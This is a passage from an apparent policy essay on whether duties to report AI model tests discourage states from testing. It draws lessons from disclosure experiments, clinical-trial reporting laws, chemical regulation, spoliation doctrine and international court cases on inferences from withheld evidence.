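A reporting template puts a blank field next to completed ones, which should make the omission more revealing. Farina and Leccese tested a similar situation. In their main treatment, the sender saw two independent numbers from 1 to 5 and could disclose both, either or neither, and the receiver guessed each one. In theory, a sender who discloses only one number must be hiding a 1.

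Senders behaved as if they expected receivers to see this. They disclosed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, about twice the rate in the game with one number, and overall disclosure rose from 57.2% to 65%. When Farina and Leccese paid players to state their beliefs accurately, senders said they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number, particularly when the sender had disclosed the other one. Receivers' beliefs barely changed, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3.

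This is partly encouraging for a template, because states may report some bad results if they are nervous about leaving gaps. The effect might not last, though, because a state that left a field blank without consequence would learn that its rivals were less suspicious than it had feared. Even with two numbers, senders still hid two-thirds of the 1s and 2s.

States could also fill in every field but reveal very little. Li and Schipper (2020) and Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) let senders give vague messages, and Farina and Leccese count both among the experiments in which unraveling remained incomplete. In an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen (2020), some senders strategically obscured verifiable information. A rule that penalises only blank fields would miss vague answers. If a form accepts "below 60" where the test produced an exact score, the reader again has to work out what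 the missing precision means, and the laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect every reader to do so.

Dickhaut and colleagues (2003), and King and Wallin in a second 1991 paper, studied a different case, in which senders might have no information to disclose. Farina and Leccese describe the results as broadly in line with the theory. In this case, as in Dye's model, the theory predicts that senders can hide some bad news even from readers who reason correctly, so training readers better would not remove the problem.

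Naive readers only partly explain silence. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) had a computer play the receiver, so senders could not profit from a receiver's naivety, yet some still failed to disclose when in theory they should have. Even under an automatic presumption, reporting parties might leave some fields blank for no good strategic reason, and treating every blank as proof of a dangerous model would sometimes be wrong.

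### When people choose whether to test

In all of these games, the sender receives the information without having to look for it. Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2019), in *How Is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected by Genetic Testing?*, added the earlier choice of whether to get the information. They wanted to know whether people would take a genetic test if health insurers could see the result. The experiment did not mention genes or insurance to its 67 subjects, who were master's students in Toulouse. Each got a sealed envelope with either a green card (low risk) or a red one (high risk), in equal proportions, and had to say whether they would pay to open it.

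Under a duty to disclose, anyone who opened the envelope paid a premium that matched the card, and anyone who left it shut paid a premium for average risk. Under the alternative rule, people with a red card could pretend they hadn't looked and pay the same premium as those who hadn't. Bardey and colleagues set this premium at five levels, from the premium for average risk up to the full premium for a red card. At the top level, the rule was an adverse presumption, because everyone who showed no result paid as if they had the worst one.

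Subjects started with €36, and opening the envelope cost €2, €4, €6 or €8. The design implies the following payoffs when it cost €2.

| Rule | Left after not testing | Left after testing (red or green) | Average gain from testing | Share who tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | €24.00 | €16.40 or €31.20 | −€0.20 | 7.5% |
| May hide; silence priced as average | €24.00 | €22.00 or €31.20 | €2.60 | close to 100% |
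| May hide; silence priced as worst | €18.40 | €16.40 or €31.20 | €5.40 | close to 100% |

Someone who tests faces the same gamble under the duty to disclose as under the presumption. The two rules differ only in how they treat someone who doesn't test, and that difference raised testing from 7.5% of participants under the duty to nearly all under the presumption. The economic models predict this result, and it is the most direct experimental support for the claim that an adverse presumption can protect testing where a bare reporting duty discourages it.

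Bardey and colleagues take the 7.5% figure to show that people are very sensitive to the risk of a bad premium, but even someone indifferent to risk would have left the envelope shut. Opening it cost at least €2 and saved only €1.80 on average, because a green card spared its holder a €3.60 precaution. If the precaution had cost €5, such a person would have tested under the duty too. The experiment therefore can't show what share of tests a reporting duty would deter among governments, many of which should have more to gain from knowing how their own models behave.

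Fewer people tested under either rule as the cost of opening the envelope rose, and nobody tested under the disclosure duty once it reached €6. Where subjects could hide a red card, the premium charged to those who stayed silent mattered more. Bardey and colleagues estimate that testing rose by 5.7 percentage points for each ten-point increase in the share of silent people who were assumed, in setting the premium, to be hiding a red card.

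The subjects' choices also imply that most of them would have preferred the duty to disclose to the full presumption. When the test cost €2, only the 7.5% who were willing to test under the duty would have chosen the presumption, and at €6 or €8 nobody would have. Everyone else was better off staying untested and paying the average premium. This fits the earlier worry that states drafting a treaty might favour a reporting duty because it lets them avoid testing.

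No insurer took part in the game, so the experimenters set the cost of silence and nobody had to interpret it. In an earlier version of the study, Bardey and De Donder reported that they had also tried repeated interactions, which did not converge on a stable level of hiding. Bardey and colleagues knew of only one other experiment on acquiring and disclosing health data, by Schudy and Utikal (2018), and it didn't examine this tradeoff. No experiment appears to combine senders who choose whether to test, live receivers who interpret their silence, and an announced rule that those receivers must presume the worst.

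### From students to governments

The students who guessed 3 knew that a number existed, that the sender had seen it and that showing it was free. A government that reads a blank field knows none of this for sure, so its problem is harder. If paid players with a clear interest in guessing well often miss the inference in the easier case, readers are not automatically sceptical of silence, and a treaty shouldn't rely on their scepticism without further reason to expect it.

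Intelligence agencies may supply such a reason. They employ analysts to look for what a rival has left out, and they can compare a blank field with intercepted messages, staff movements or the rival's past conduct. They also start from distrust, whereas the students in these experiments have no particular reason to fear one another. An agency might therefore make the opposite mistake and infer a hidden danger when a laboratory had only run out of money for the test. None of these experiments measures that error in intelligence analysts.

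A treaty body is different again, because several governments have to agree on what it says. Its members might all privately assume the worst about a blank field and still record it as a late submission, to spare an ally or keep a negotiation going. A student's guess in the laboratory is both a belief and a decision, and the student is paid for getting it right, so the games don't measure how often diplomats would believe one thing and vote for another.

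## Whether disclosure duties have reduced testing in other fields

Tests that were never run are hard to count. An experimenter can record every subject who chooses not to see a piece of information, but a chemical company that decides against a toxicity study usually leaves no record of the decision. Perhaps for this reason, people have claimed that disclosure duties discourage testing far more often than they have measured it. Drug trials are the best exception, because an ethics board must approve research on human subjects before it starts, so outsiders can find out that a trial exists, and commercial databases track drug projects from one stage to the next.

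### Drug trials under the American reporting law

The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of last measuring a patient for the trial's main outcome. The duty applies to failures as well as successes, but not to phase 1 trials, the small early studies of a new drug. According to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, stopping a trial early removes the duty only if nobody had enrolled. The first enrollment is a fairly good way to define where a test run begins.

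In the year Congress passed the law, Cahoy (2007), in *Medical Product Information Incentives and the Transparency Paradox*, warned that such duties could discourage testing. Each piece of bad news about a drug exposes its maker to lawsuits, so a company that must publish everything can limit its liability by running fewer voluntary trials. Cahoy proposed limiting the use in court of findings that companies disclose promptly. His article argues from what a rational company would do and doesn't count any trials.

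Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, tricks and transparency*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. They distinguish a registry, which shows that a trial exists, from a database of results. They find that if the registry is compulsory, everyone will learn all the results even when the database is voluntary, presumably because a company can no longer claim that it ran no trial. But full transparency reduces what companies gain from trials, so they run fewer. Dahm and colleagues therefore prefer, in principle, a voluntary database with no compulsory registry. They give the compulsory registry qualified support where doctors can't correctly anticipate whether a company will have run a trial. This may be common, given how little the laboratory subjects inferred from silence.

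*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the prediction directly. It followed more than 6,500 drug projects at about 1,000 companies from 2002 to 2012. A financial crisis began soon after the law passed, so simply comparing the years before and after would have been weak evidence of the law's effect. Hsu and colleagues instead used an earlier change to construct a comparison group. In 2004 the leading medical journals had announced that they would require authors to register their trials in a public database. Academics need to publish, so they reasoned that much of the detail of academic trials was already public by 2007. The law should then have mattered most for diseases that only companies were working on, and less for those with many academic trials.

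After the law, companies started fewer projects on the diseases it affected most. A 20-percentage-point rise in companies' share of a disease's projects was associated with a 6.5% fall in new phase 2 and phase 3 projects, which test whether a drug works in patients. Companies also abandoned more of their existing projects. The same 20-point rise increased the yearly chance of suspension by about half a percentage point, from an average of 11%.

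One weakness of the study is that suspensions were already rising from 2004, although the result held in a check that allowed for a moderate trend of this kind. Another is that Hsu and colleagues counted a project as suspended if its owner had announced nothing for four or five years, depending on the phase, which is itself a small adverse presumption. They report similar results when they count only announced suspensions.

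A larger difficulty is that Hsu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to companies learning from one another's failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to give up on a drug after rivals had given up on similar ones, as if it saw an opening in the market. Once the law let it read the details of the rivals' trials, their failures made it more likely to give up too. This response came mostly from companies with a weak record of moving drugs forward, and it was strongest when the company that failed had a good record. Dahm and colleagues' model describes a different mechanism, in which a company avoids a trial because its own results might look bad. Such avoidance could still explain some of the fall, but Hsu and colleagues don't measure it separately.

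A drug company also can't skip its trials and sell the drug anyway, so if it doesn't start phase 2, it has dropped the product. Some of the missing trials would have tested drugs that were never going to work, and Hsu and colleagues find that reports of serious side effects fell for the companies the law affected most. They also estimate that 7.6 million more years of healthy life could have been saved if the diseases where projects grew slowly had received as much investment as the others. The worry for a treaty is that a state will skip the test and keep the AI model, which this evidence doesn't cover.

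### Slower trials, and perhaps more of them

Sponsors widely ignored the 2007 law, partly because it was unclear which trials it covered. The Final Rule, a regulation in force from January 2017, clarified this and extended the duty to more trials. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared phase 2 trials before and after this change in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*. The share with results on the register within two years of completion rose from 68% to 78%. Most of the increase came from failed or inconclusive trials, for which the share rose from 60% to 75%, compared with a rise from 85% to 92% for successful trials. So the clearer duty did lead companies to disclose unfavourable results they had been withholding.

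The trials also became slower. The median phase 2 trial took about 700 days before the rule and about 900 after it. The share of phase 1 trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Among cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites fell from about eight to fewer than four.

Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to see one another's results. In their model, two companies each choose whether to pay for a trial now or wait one period. If their drugs are similar enough, a company would rather let its rival go first and learn from the outcome, and waiting becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to disclose. Waiting can also help when the drugs have nothing in common, because a company that sees its rival fail knows the market is still open. In the data, companies were less likely to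 start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but their results had not yet been reported, and this pattern appeared only from 2017.

That last finding is the best evidence for their explanation. Most of the others are before-and-after comparisons, and Cunningham and colleagues admit that those changes could have other causes, such as a general rise in costs. The reporting duty starts at phase 2, so the slower move from phase 1 to phase 2 may be partly due to companies putting off the duty itself.

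In a third study, by contrast, Wang, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, found that the number of new trials rose after the reporting duty was extended to trials of products that regulators had not approved. The increase appeared about a year after the change and lasted. It came from trials of existing drugs. Wang calls this a "fast-follow" strategy, in which companies read what had failed elsewhere and tried known drugs where the prospects looked better. Hsu and colleagues counted only new-drug projects, so the two results may be compatible. A disclosure duty could make companies more cautious about novel drugs and keener on familiar ones.

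All three studies explain their results mainly by what companies learn from others, so I would not cite any of them as proof that a duty to report leads people to avoid tests for fear of the results. They do suggest a problem that the simple treaty example left out. If two governments have similar AI models and must share every result, each may prefer that the other pay for the expensive tests first.

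### How complete the reports are

Early compliance with the 2007 law was poor. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, by Anderson and colleagues (2015), identified 13,327 trials that had ended between 2008 and August 2012 and were very likely to fall under the law. Sponsors had posted results within a year for only 13.4% of them. Some of those trials probably fell outside the law, but researchers could see this only after the Final Rule clarified what the law covered.

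With the clearer definition, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, could check all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of them and at any time for 63.8%, and the on-time share had stopped improving more than a year earlier. Reporting was a little better by 2026, when the American medicines regulator announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers to remind them.

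Besides writing to sponsors, the FDA can fine them upwards of $10,000 for each day a report is late. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) pointed out that the agency's website shows no such fine in the previous five years. The lack of fines limits what the drug studies can show about whether disclosure duties reduce testing, since a duty that sponsors can safely ignore gives them little reason to avoid a trial.

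A compulsory registry was supposed to make sponsors report their results, but plainly some still don't. One possible reason is that much of the failure to report isn't strategic. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting were 17 times higher for the most experienced sponsors than for the least experienced. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. Two lawyers told Al-Faruque that sponsors are often unaware of the duty, or forget the deadline when busy with other work.

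But some reports seem to have been withheld deliberately. Among trials with overdue reports, those run by companies were more likely than others to stay unreported. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, sponsors reported successes much more often than failures before 2017.

Even a completed form can be uninformative. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect, or a p-value (a measure of statistical significance), for the first main outcome. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the register with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the large phase 3 trials they checked. Research described by the Rotterdam School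 of Management (2025) found that some companies under competitive pressure edit their stated research objectives after the trial ends. The equivalent under a treaty would be setting a test's pass mark after seeing the score.

Europe has had much the same experience with a similar rule. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* found that half of the trials due to report results had not done so. The register contained so many errors and contradictions that nobody could tell whether some trials were due to report.

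### Chemicals, lead paint and genetic tests

Outside medicine, the evidence on testing is much thinner. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at once if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. This duty doesn't require the company to look for such information. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that American environmental law gives companies good reason to stay ignorant of the harm they do, because knowing about it exposes them to regulation and lawsuits.

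There is some circumstantial evidence that disclosure duties reduce testing. A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must notify the EPA and send any test data it already has, but it generally doesn't have to produce any. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. Companies may have avoided testing so that they would have nothing to disclose, or they may have skipped tests because they were expensive and not required. Without a comparison group, the figure can't distinguish between these explanations.

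In the best-known episode under the substantial-risk duty, companies ran studies but withheld the results. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced and capped penalties to companies that searched their files and handed over studies they should already have reported. They sent in more than 10,000, some of which they had held for years. The duty to report had not stopped these companies from testing, though they may have tested because they didn't expect the EPA to enforce it. We also can't tell from the number of studies submitted how many others companies decided not to run.

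Lead paint is a purer case of a duty to disclose without a duty to test. Under a 1992 law, anyone who sells or lets most American housing built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know of and hand over any reports they have, but they don't have to inspect for it. The standard form has a box for sellers who have no knowledge of lead paint. Owners who have never tested can tick it truthfully, but they lose that option if they test and find lead. Critics have often pointed out that this kind of nil return rewards owners for not knowing. There doesn't seem to be a good measurement of how many owners skip the test for this reason. Measuring it would be difficult because most owners never test for anything, and it's hard to identify the few who would have tested if they didn't have to disclose the results.

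The law partly remedies this by allowing buyers ten days to arrange their own inspection before they commit. The person who bears the risk can therefore find out even if the owner prefers not to know. A rival government would want the same right to inspect an AI model, but few governments would grant it.

Most of the evidence on genetic tests is about what people say they would do. Surveys have repeatedly found people who say that worries about insurance would put them off a test. Saying so doesn't commit them to anything, and someone who doesn't want bad news may find insurance a more respectable reason to decline. In the Toulouse experiment with the sealed envelopes, people did avoid the information when they had to disclose it, but the risk was invented and only a few euros were at stake.

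Some evidence comes from real patients. For many years, Australian life insurers couldn't make applicants take a genetic test but could ask for the results of any they had already taken. *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?* (Keogh et al., 2009) examined people from families with inherited bowel cancer. More of them declined to learn their results when they had been told what the results could mean for their insurance. These people were making a choice about a real and frightening test, so the finding deserves more weight than a survey. Its weakness is that the insurers' rule stayed the same throughout, and only what people knew about it changed. The insurance warning may also have made the whole offer sound more alarming.

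There is direct evidence that some patients avoid a test when they are told that insurers can ask for the result. There is also evidence of fewer new drug projects and slower trials, but mostly for reasons other than disclosure duties. For chemicals and lead paint, there are plausible arguments that disclosure duties reduce testing, but very little measurement. The lack of good data doesn't show that the effect is small, but nobody can estimate its size and apply that estimate to states.

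### A duty to test, backed by exclusion

The European Union took a different approach to chemicals. REACH, the regulation that came into force in 2007, requires anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. One of its articles is headed "No data, no market". A company can't simply declare that it has no data. If it doesn't supply the data, it can't legally sell the substance, whether the reason is a bad result, a lost file or a test that never took place.

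REACH's registration requirement worked if measured by the number of forms filed. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had sent the European Chemicals Agency almost 90,000 registrations for more than 21,000 substances. The contrast with American notices for new chemicals is striking, but the figures aren't directly comparable because most REACH registrations were for substances already on sale.

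A registration does not always involve new tests, though. A company can rely on old studies, argue that its substance will behave like a similar one that has been tested, or argue that a particular test is unnecessary. These options serve the good purpose of sparing animals, and the regulation treats new animal tests as a last resort. But they also let a company fill in every field without learning anything new about its product.

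German federal authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the dossiers they had examined for the highest-volume chemicals failed to meet the requirements. The European agency found important safety information missing from roughly three-quarters of the dossiers it checked that year. The agency picks many dossiers because it already suspects a gap, so its figure overstates the problem across the whole register. The German figure is the better guide to high-volume substances.

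Part of the trouble was that a computer decided whether a dossier was complete. It could check whether a field contained text, but not whether the text gave a reason for leaving out a test. From 2016, agency staff checked some of these entries by hand before accepting a registration. The law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of dossiers in more depth, and the European Commission raised this to 20% in 2020. A company with a poor dossier could go on selling, often for years, while the agency asked for more data, so in practice market access depended more on submitting a completed form than on providing adequate data.

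Even so, REACH handles untested products better than the American laws do. A company that files a weak dossier still tells the regulator which substance it sells and what it claims to know about it, and the regulator can then demand the missing study. Under the lead-paint rule, an owner who ticks "no knowledge" has done everything the law requires.

### Why governments may behave differently

A government has reasons for testing an AI model that have no equivalent for a landlord or a patient. Its armed forces need to know whether a model can break into a network before they rely on it to do so, and the same test shows how dangerous the model would be in someone else's hands. A reporting duty is unlikely to stop this testing. The government would more likely move it into a classified programme and describe it as something other than safety testing. The number of reported tests would then fall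 while the real number stayed the same, which is the reverse of the problem with unrun drug trials.

Military need gives states less reason to continue other kinds of test. A general wants to know what a model can do, and probably whether it obeys orders, but has less use for a study of whether a commercial chatbot helps amateurs with pathogens. If a reporting duty reduces testing by states at all, it would probably first reduce tests for dangers that fall mainly on civilians.

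The other difference is that all these laws have a regulator. REACH depends on an authority that can keep a substance off the market, but no authority can stop a government from using its own model at home. Other states could refuse to import a model that comes without test data. That would matter to a country that hopes to sell AI abroad, but very little to one that wants it for its army. Even with the power to fine, the regulator under the American clinical trial law went years without fining anyone.

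That law also provides a small example of a government reporting on itself, because federal agencies sponsor trials too. Of the sponsor types DeVito and colleagues examined, the US government was the worst at meeting the deadline. It reported on time for 31.4% of its trials, even though it had written the law itself and had no foreign rival reading the results.

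## What courts and tribunals infer from missing evidence

A court can penalize a party for withholding evidence by deciding the disputed fact against it. English judges were doing this by 1722, when a chimney sweep's boy sued a London goldsmith in the King's Bench case *Armory v Delamirie*. The boy had found a jewel and taken it to the goldsmith's to learn what it was. According to the law report, the goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh the jewel, then told his master it came to three halfpence. The boy refused the money and asked for his jewel back, but got only the empty socket.

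The jurors had to value stones they had never seen. Chief Justice Pratt told them to presume the strongest against the goldsmith and award the value of the best jewels, unless he produced the jewel and showed that it was not "of the finest water".

The direction in *Armory v Delamirie* was harsh, but other jewellers had testified what the finest stones that would fit the socket were worth, and this capped the value the jury could presume. If the stones were poor, the goldsmith could also have escaped the presumption by producing them. Nobody doubted that the stones existed, because the boy had carried them into the shop, whereas a rival's missing AI test may never have taken place.

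### What a party must prove about lost records

Modern courts require more before they draw an adverse inference, especially when the party no longer has the evidence. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), the federal appeals court in New York set out a widely used American test for spoliation. The party seeking the inference must show that its opponent controlled the evidence, had a duty to preserve it when it was destroyed, and had a culpable state of mind. The evidence must also have been relevant, meaning that a reasonable juror could find it would have helped the party seeking the inference. The duty to preserve normally begins when a party ought to expect a lawsuit. Before then, a company is largely free to delete its data, so this doctrine would have little effect under a treaty without a record-keeping rule.

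Judges disagreed most about the state of mind required. The New York court held that ordinary negligence could be enough. It seems fairer to put the risk of a lost file on the party that lost it than on an opponent who never had it. Joseph (2015), in *Rule 37(e)*, counted five federal appeals courts that accepted negligence in at least some circumstances. Weil (2019) noted that other courts punished only intentional or bad-faith loss. A company operating nationwide could not know which standard would apply to a deleted mailbox. The committee that later changed the rule found that companies were spending far too much on keeping everything because they feared one slip would lose them a case.

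The change came in 2015 with an amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers only electronic records. According to Skadden (2018), a judge may order a remedy only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep information it should have kept, and that information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss has hurt the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable, telling the jury to presume so, dismissing a claim or entering judgment by default. Joseph explains that once a judge has found this intent, nobody has to prove separately that the loss did harm.

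The committee's main reason was that someone who deletes a file to keep it out of court probably thought it would hurt their case. Accidental loss is no more likely to affect harmful files than helpful ones, so a file lost that way may have favoured either side.

Suppose 90 laboratories have each tested a model and, using the risk scores from the earlier examples, 30 of them got a 10, 30 a 50 and 30 a 90. A tenth of each group loses its records by accident, and nine other laboratories with a 90 delete theirs on purpose. The 18 missing results then average 70. A court that presumes a 90 every time is wrong about six laboratories, and one that presumes a 50 gives all nine deliberate deleters a lower risk score than they earned. If the court can identify those nine, it can presume a 90 for them and a 50 for the rest, which is the rest's average. The intent standard aims at this outcome, but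 it works only if judges can tell deliberate deletion from accidental loss.

Intent is difficult to prove when records are deleted routinely. Google let employees turn off the history in their work chats, which meant the messages were deleted after 24 hours. In a lawsuit by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had meant to keep such chats out of litigation, and he told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the US government's case about Google's search business, declined to sanction the company for the same practice because a sanction would not have changed his finding against it.

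Judges also didn't all adopt the new rule at once. *Amended Rule 37(e)* counted about 100 trial-court opinions that applied or mentioned the rule, and more than 60 decisions that ignored it, often without explanation. Mondaq's *Courts Are Closely Following Amended Rule 37(e)'s Limits on Sanctions* was more positive, reporting that judges were no longer imposing severe sanctions for negligence. But it reviewed cases decided under the rule, so it would have missed the judges who overlooked it.

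Under an AI treaty with the same standard, a state whose contractor wiped a server by mistake would be fairly safe from an adverse inference. A state that had deliberately arranged for the mistake to happen would also be fairly safe, because no foreign judge could question the official who intended it.

### Tests that nobody ran

Spoliation doctrine applies only to records that once existed. Allman (2024) describes Rule 37(e) as covering information "that should have been preserved", which cannot include the result of a test that was never run.

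The US Supreme Court considered a related question in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Police in Tucson had collected the clothes of a boy who had been sexually assaulted but hadn't refrigerated them, and experts could no longer get a useful result from the stains. A jury convicted Larry Youngblood, who argued that proper tests might have cleared him. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence did not violate his right to a fair trial unless the police had acted in bad faith. It added that the police had no constitutional duty to perform any particular tests.

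The judge at Youngblood's trial told the jurors that if the state had allowed evidence to be lost, they could infer that the truth was against the state's interest. They convicted him anyway. In 2000 a newer DNA test on the remaining evidence showed that he was innocent. This is only one case, but it shows that an optional inference may have little effect when the people deciding have already made up their minds, and that a lenient rule about lost evidence can leave a wrongful conviction in place.

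Other parts of the law do cover tests that nobody ran. An injured customer can argue that a manufacturer was negligent not to test its product, and the court can then enforce a duty to test after the fact. She has to show that a careful company would have run the test. Even if she succeeds, she has shown a failure of care but not what the result would have been.

A treaty that borrowed only the spoliation doctrine would therefore have the same weakness as mandatory reporting, because a state could face an adverse inference for losing its test records but not for never having tested.

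### Europe's presumption of a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) goes further than American law on withheld evidence. It makes companies liable for harm that their defective products cause to people, their property or their personal data, and it counts software as a product. If an injured person gives a national court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

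The claimant doesn't have to show that the company meant to hide anything. The rule is an adverse presumption, which the company can still rebut, most obviously by producing the evidence it withheld. The claimant must also prove the damage and the causal link, although the court presumes the link too if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

Companies are likely to object most to losing their trade secrets. The Directive requires judges to weigh the protection of those secrets when deciding how much evidence to order disclosed, and allows them to keep a secret confidential during and after the case. A company that thinks its test methods are valuable therefore has a reason to ask for a closed hearing, but not to ignore the order.

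The Directive is less clear about destroyed files. A company that deleted its test results years before the lawsuit might argue that they were no longer at its disposal, and national courts will have to decide whether to accept that. If nobody ran the test, there was never a result to disclose, but the same presumption also applies when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. A legal duty to test might work in the same way, so that a missing test would count against the company.

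The law firm CMS expects the presumption to tempt manufacturers to hand over masses of material. Bird & Bird called it "a sort of reversal of the burden of proof" in *Has the revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof* and expected it to matter more than the Directive's other presumptions. Both law firms advise companies, so they have some reason to stress the danger. But the worry about volume is fair, because a damaging test is easy to overlook among a million harmless files. Judges can partly address it by ordering a company to present the evidence in an understandable form, as long as the cost is proportionate.

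Nobody can check these predictions yet. As corrected in May 2026, the Directive covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

Public authorities in England must be frank about the facts when they defend a decision in court. Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* traces this duty of candour to essentially the same reasoning as the goldsmith's case. International courts have much less control over the governments that appear before them. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states that consent to its jurisdiction, can call for documents and take formal note of a refusal, but its Statute leaves open what should follow.

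The Court faced this problem in its first case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It first suggested that Albania had, although Albania had no navy. It then focused on two Yugoslav ships, relying on a former Yugoslav officer who said he had seen sailors loading mines. The judges found this evidence too weak for such a serious charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

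In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory does not prove that the state knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, so the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court added that a state asked for an explanation can't merely plead ignorance, and may have to describe what it did to find out. The same demand would be useful against a government that repeatedly files nil returns.

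The judges then turned to indirect evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. When it learned of the minefield, it protested strongly about British ships but not about the mines. It opened no inquiry, although Greece did so at once. The minelayers would have needed more than two hours, at times within about 500 metres of the shore. The Court sent naval experts to the coast, where they ran a blacked-out boat past a monastery on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it.

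Eleven of the sixteen judges held Albania responsible. Judge Zoričić objected that the new Albanian government had no experience of diplomacy, so its odd behaviour proved little. He added that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that the known lookout posts might have seen ships pass without realising they were laying mines. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, concluded that the Court's liberal approach to evidence had in practice shifted the burden of proof, although the Court had said it was not doing so.

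Britain also withheld evidence in the same case. Albania complained that the warships had come to spy and intimidate. One captain's report on the Albanian coastal defences referred to orders called XCU, so the Court asked to see them. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court said it could not infer from the refusal anything different from what the actual events suggested, and decided by fourteen votes to two that the passage had been lawful.

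The Court held Albania's silence against it but did not do the same with Britain's, which a critic could reasonably call lopsided. However, a good deal of independent evidence pointed to Albania's knowledge, whereas the British ships had kept their guns in the normal position and had not fired even after the mines exploded. The Court used silence to strengthen a case that other facts supported. On that approach, a missing AI test would add weight to other signs of danger, such as a government suddenly halting a release, but would prove very little alone.

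The Court also had to decide whether Britain could collect the evidence itself. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers cut 22 mines in Albanian waters against Albania's clear wishes. Britain argued that it had to secure the proof before someone removed it. The Court rejected this argument because only the most powerful states could use such a right, and it declared that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. It still relied on the mines to establish what had damaged the ships' hulls. A tribunal might face the same situation if a state submitted test results that its spies had stolen from a rival.

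### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

The Court was more reserved in 2007, when it decided whether Serbia was responsible for genocide in Bosnia. The most important documents were the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed Yugoslavia's armed forces. Serbia had given them to the war crimes tribunal trying Slobodan Milošević, but parts remained hidden from the public and from Bosnia. According to a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, lawyers involved said that officials from Belgrade had pleaded national security but had openly wanted the passages removed to protect Serbia's position in the Bosnian case.

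Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to order production of the full text, but the judges declined. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling* reports that, according to Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, the Court said it already had enough evidence. The Court later found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but did not find that Serbia had committed it or been an accomplice.

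The Court's vice-president thought this was badly wrong. Al-Khasawneh (2007), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, argued that the hidden passages could reasonably have been expected to bear on the central questions of intent and Serbia's control over the killers. The majority had answered that Bosnia had extensive documentation, especially from the war crimes tribunal, and that the Court "has not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. Al-Khasawneh pointed out that the Statute calls for the Court to note the refusal, not Bosnia's suggestion, and that the majority drew no conclusion from either. He would have shifted the burden of proof or allowed more liberal inferences, as in the Corfu case.

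The majority's view has some merit, because a court needs very strong proof to hold a state responsible for genocide, and a hidden paragraph could contain troop numbers as easily as an order to kill. The decision not to ask for the minutes is harder to defend. If the Court had ordered Serbia to produce them, the judges would have had either the minutes or a formal refusal to weigh. If an AI treaty let its panel decide whether to ask for secret information, the panel would also be tempted not to, because a powerful government might publicly refuse and the panel could do nothing about it.

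### States that withhold files from the people they harmed

The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to draw inferences against governments that fail to produce evidence. Its cases are usually between an individual and a state that has all the records, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to provide the facilities the Court needs to investigate. The Court's rules also allow it to draw whatever inferences it thinks appropriate when evidence is not produced.

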